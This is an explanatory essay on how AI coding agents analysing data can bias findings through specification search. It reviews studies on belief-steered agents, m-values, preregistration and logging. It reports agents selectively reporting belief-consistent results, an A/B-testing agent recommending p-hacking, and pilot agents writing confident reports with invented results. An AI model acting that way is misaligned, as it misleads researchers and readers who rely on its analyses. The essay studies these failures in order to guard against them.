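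Many of these are defensible, but trying a lot of them and reporting only the best inflates the result. Suppose the estimates from different specifications are scattered around the true effect in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate would then average:

| Specifications tried | If the true effect is 0 | If the true effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
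| 100 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Real specifications overlap, so the inflation would usually grow more slowly than this. The confidence interval wouldn't show the inflation, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the analyst's choice of specification.

Human researchers have the same problem. When 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. Time limits how many analyses a person can try, but an agent can try 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

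### What opposing beliefs did

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief is enough to change an agent's findings. They gave each agent a short paragraph expressing an opinion, such as that immigration undermines support for welfare, and told it to analyse the data rigorously using its best statistical judgement. They never told it to reach a particular result.

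The agents studied four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposite, making 160 in all. Each agent was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. It fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 results as its main finding.

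On immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose views were on record. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures. Opposing beliefs also led the agents to different findings on the other three questions.

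The team then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents still produced a gap of 0.008, so the disagreement must have come from their choices.

The agents' disagreement looked even larger when measured by statistical significance. A *z-statistic* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant. The gap in z-statistics was 5.7 between the two groups of agents, compared with 0.6 between the human teams.

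### How the gap arose

The agents' beliefs affected both what they tried and what they reported. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged as they used each round to decide what to try next. The gap widened again at the end, because the specification an agent chose to report fitted its belief better than its average specification from the tenth round. Both steps contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

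In one case, two agents ran almost the same simple regression and found that support for welfare was slightly lower in countries with more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained the result, so it looked only at changes within each country. This was a sound reason for the adjustment, and an unbiased analyst might have done the same. On average, the adjustment actually made a positive result slightly less likely.

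The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Specifications that counted immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that counted arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of counting arrivals.

### Why reviewers miss it

A second agent checked each report and repaired errors. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then reviewed the 160 reports and found no major methodological error in 137 of them (86%). The results above come only from those 137. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports, three to a report, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). Reports from both sides passed.

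The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an analysis was sound. But better reviewers might not have solved the problem, because the reviewers were shown only a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as in a typical published paper, and nothing about the other 99. A reader of the finished report would be in the same position.

### The m-value

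Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* (for "multiverse"), a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run. It equals twice the share of acceptable analyses with a result at or below the reported one, or twice the share with a result at or above it, whichever is smaller. If 30 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06.

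A p-value compares a result with those expected from new data under the same analysis, whereas an m-value compares it with those from other analyses of the same data. A result with a small p-value and a small m-value would be hard to explain by luck in the sample, but it would depend on an unusual choice of analysis.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so the team estimates the m-value from a sample of them. It calls this method Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it ran 60 agents, a third pro-immigration, a third anti-immigration and a third with no stated belief. They tried about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the checks. This cost about $100. Researchers can use the same sample to judge any other result on that question from the same data.

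The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval was 0.014 wide. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore added much more uncertainty than sampling error did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the human teams had reported. If these were typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

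Another possibility is that people analyse data in more varied ways than agents do. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found that Claude Code's estimates varied less than human ones on some outcomes in the same survey. If the agents' range is too narrow, ordinary human results will look extreme.

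An m-value therefore depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts used to produce it. When Miao's team rebuilt the sample with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. That is reassuring, but the two agents may make similar analysis choices. In Alizadeh's experiment, their specifications were more similar to each other than to the human ones.

Even a perfectly estimated m-value doesn't show whether a result is true. Thousands of analyses can share the same flaw, such as a badly worded survey question. The best analysis may also be rare, for example if few agents find the right way to deal with a misleading comparison between countries.

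### Evidence of more restraint

Two other experiments found that agents were harder to sway. For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions on data from four papers. The agents refused plain requests to *p-hack*, or try different analyses until one is significant. Hints about the hoped-for result shifted their estimates only modestly. Some other requests made the agents less restrained.

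Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the immigration question, using newer models than Miao's team did. They separated the agents' choice of analysis from their *verdict*, the written conclusion about whether the hypothesis is supported. In some runs, the prompt opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies:

| Agent | Average effect, neutral prompt | Average effect, stated belief | Verdicts of support, neutral prompt | Verdicts of support, stated belief |
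|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | −0.008 | −0.007 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex | −0.008 | −0.007 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

With a neutral prompt, neither agent sought an exciting result. Most of their estimates had confidence intervals that included zero, and most of their verdicts didn't support the hypothesis. The stated belief changed some of their methods, but not the average estimate.

The evidence on verdicts is less clear. With only 20 runs of each kind, the change in Claude Code's rate of supportive verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The null result is therefore inconclusive, although Alizadeh and colleagues write that the belief did not shift the verdicts.

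Some requests also weakened the assistants' restraint when they analysed data. In one case, Claude Code's verdicts changed far more than its estimates did, so checking only the estimates would have missed the problem. Codex changed little. Human researchers' verdicts can also diverge from their numerical results. Across 73 teams that studied the same question, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

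### Why the experiments disagree

Miao's set-up gave beliefs more chances to influence the result. Miao's team told the agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round and to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. The agents then had to pick one result out of 100. Alizadeh's team stated the belief once and averaged over all the specifications an agent ran, which leaves out most of the effect of choosing among them. It also compared a belief with no belief, whereas Miao's team compared two opposite beliefs.

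The experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, since Miao's agents also started out with almost no gap. Mentioning an opinion once may have little effect on an agent, but repeatedly asking it for further analyses could have much more. Nobody has tested this directly. Running Miao's experiment with the belief stated only once would be a good start.

Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with these tests. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, such as dropping the data from unfavourable days. The staff wanted positive results, which is a more realistic pressure than a paragraph about immigration.

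### Variation between AI analysts

Agents can also disagree when nobody has given them a belief. In *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, Ciprian describes an experiment by Gao and Xiao in which the agents had the same data and instructions. Their results differed substantially because they made different reasonable choices, not errors.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four Claude and Qwen models on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and an American election survey. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the analyses (67%). Among these, the share that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for support by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The last prompt openly encouraged p-hacking, so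 these figures show how far a determined user can steer an agent rather than how much agents skew results by themselves.

The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents prompted to seek support for the hypothesis, compared with less than a quarter of the others. It caught many of the worst cases, but the remaining analyses still favoured the hypothesis. In the programming trial, for example, agents prompted to seek support removed outliers much more often. Researchers sometimes do this for good reasons.

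Some other failures were cruder. In early pilot runs, a technical fault stopped some agents from opening the data, and they wrote confident reports with invented results. Others reported the published red-card findings from memory. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who can't find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Better models should make fewer crude errors, but they could also be better at finding respectable reasons for biased choices.

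### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration should become standard in experiments that use AI models as participants, because extra runs cost so little that searching for a good result can become routine and largely invisible. The same reasoning applies when an agent analyses the data.

The plan has to cover exclusions, controls and the statistical model as well as what to measure and estimate. Miao's agents still diverged when the team fixed both the outcome and the measure of immigration, and Bertran's diverged even though they were told what quantity to estimate. The plan also needs a rule for the verdict, such as "support the hypothesis only if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant negative effect". Someone other than the agent should check that it kept to the plan, because in Alizadeh's neutral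 runs Claude Code planned about 20 specifications on average and ran 53.

Preregistration works best before the data exist, but people usually give an assistant data they already have. A developer could let the assistant explore half of the data and test its chosen specification once on the other half. This reduces statistical power. In the invented puzzle experiment, testing on 400 people instead of 800 would cut the chance of detecting the effect from 81% to 52%. With only 100 people, as in Kucharski's data, it would be more sensible to call the result a hypothesis and wait for new data.

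### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers also use language models to label data, for example to judge from food diaries on which of two days someone ate less. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister the prompt, settings and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they preregister, they can't tune the prompt to it.

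Researchers tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. One task was to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, which they assumed were all written by humans. The other used food diaries. On the peer-review task, 17 of 23 false findings (73.9%) did not carry over to the next model. On the food diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not. In a test the team had preregistered, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared. The average wait for a new model would have been 14.5 days.

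The food-diary result is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53% of cases, usually 53 out of 100. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If the labels were no better than coin tosses, about 69% of the false findings would disappear with the next model or a second run of the old one. The peer-review task is better evidence because the right answer was zero, but it has only 23 cases.

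The method also doesn't solve the problem Miao's team found, because it only protects a fixed procedure for labelling data. An agent that chooses its own regressions could still search through an existing dataset, no matter how new the model is.

### Logging and reporting the full range

An agent can record every specification it runs, which human researchers rarely do. A reader of that record could see that a result was the best of 100. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes an audit, now in use, that checks finished sessions for searches across many measures and for exclusions or test extensions made after seeing the results. The audit separates exploratory analysis from confirmatory tests.

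A log of one session isn't enough if the user can throw away the others. At Miao's prices, someone could run 50 sessions for $84 and submit only the most convenient one. A university or journal could reduce this risk by asking for the log of every session on a dataset, preferably from the company that runs the agent rather than from the user.

The assistant should also report the range of results. A *specification curve* does this by plotting the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one. In words, the answer on immigration might be:

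> These data don't settle whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Agents ran 4,392 analyses that passed review, and 71% of them found lower support where immigration was higher. The typical difference was small, at about 0.2 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. Results depended heavily on how immigration was measured. Analyses that counted immigrants already in a country mostly found lower support, while those that counted new arrivals were more likely to find higher support.

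The 71% is not the probability that immigration reduces support. All the analyses use the same survey, so counting them has the same weakness as counting papers. The choice of specifications can also be biased. Someone who dislikes a finding could add dozens of poor ones to make it look fragile. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about researchers choosing their own robustness checks. An assistant should therefore give the result of the planned analysis first and then the range, with the reasons for including each type of specification.

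### Publishing the assistant's null results

Logs would also preserve null results that might otherwise be lost when the user closes the session. Researchers often don't write up null results, but an agent already has the code, the estimate and the confidence interval, so with the user's permission it could draft a short entry for a database of null results. This could help most in fields such as political science, where Briggs and colleagues found that very few abstracts report only null results.

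Automatic publication could create a new distortion. If 1,000 people asked their assistants the same question about the same public survey, the database could fill with 1,000 copies of one null result. The database should therefore keep a single entry for each question and dataset, and add new specifications to that entry. The entry should include positive results too, since a collection of only null results would be as selective as a journal that publishes only positive ones.
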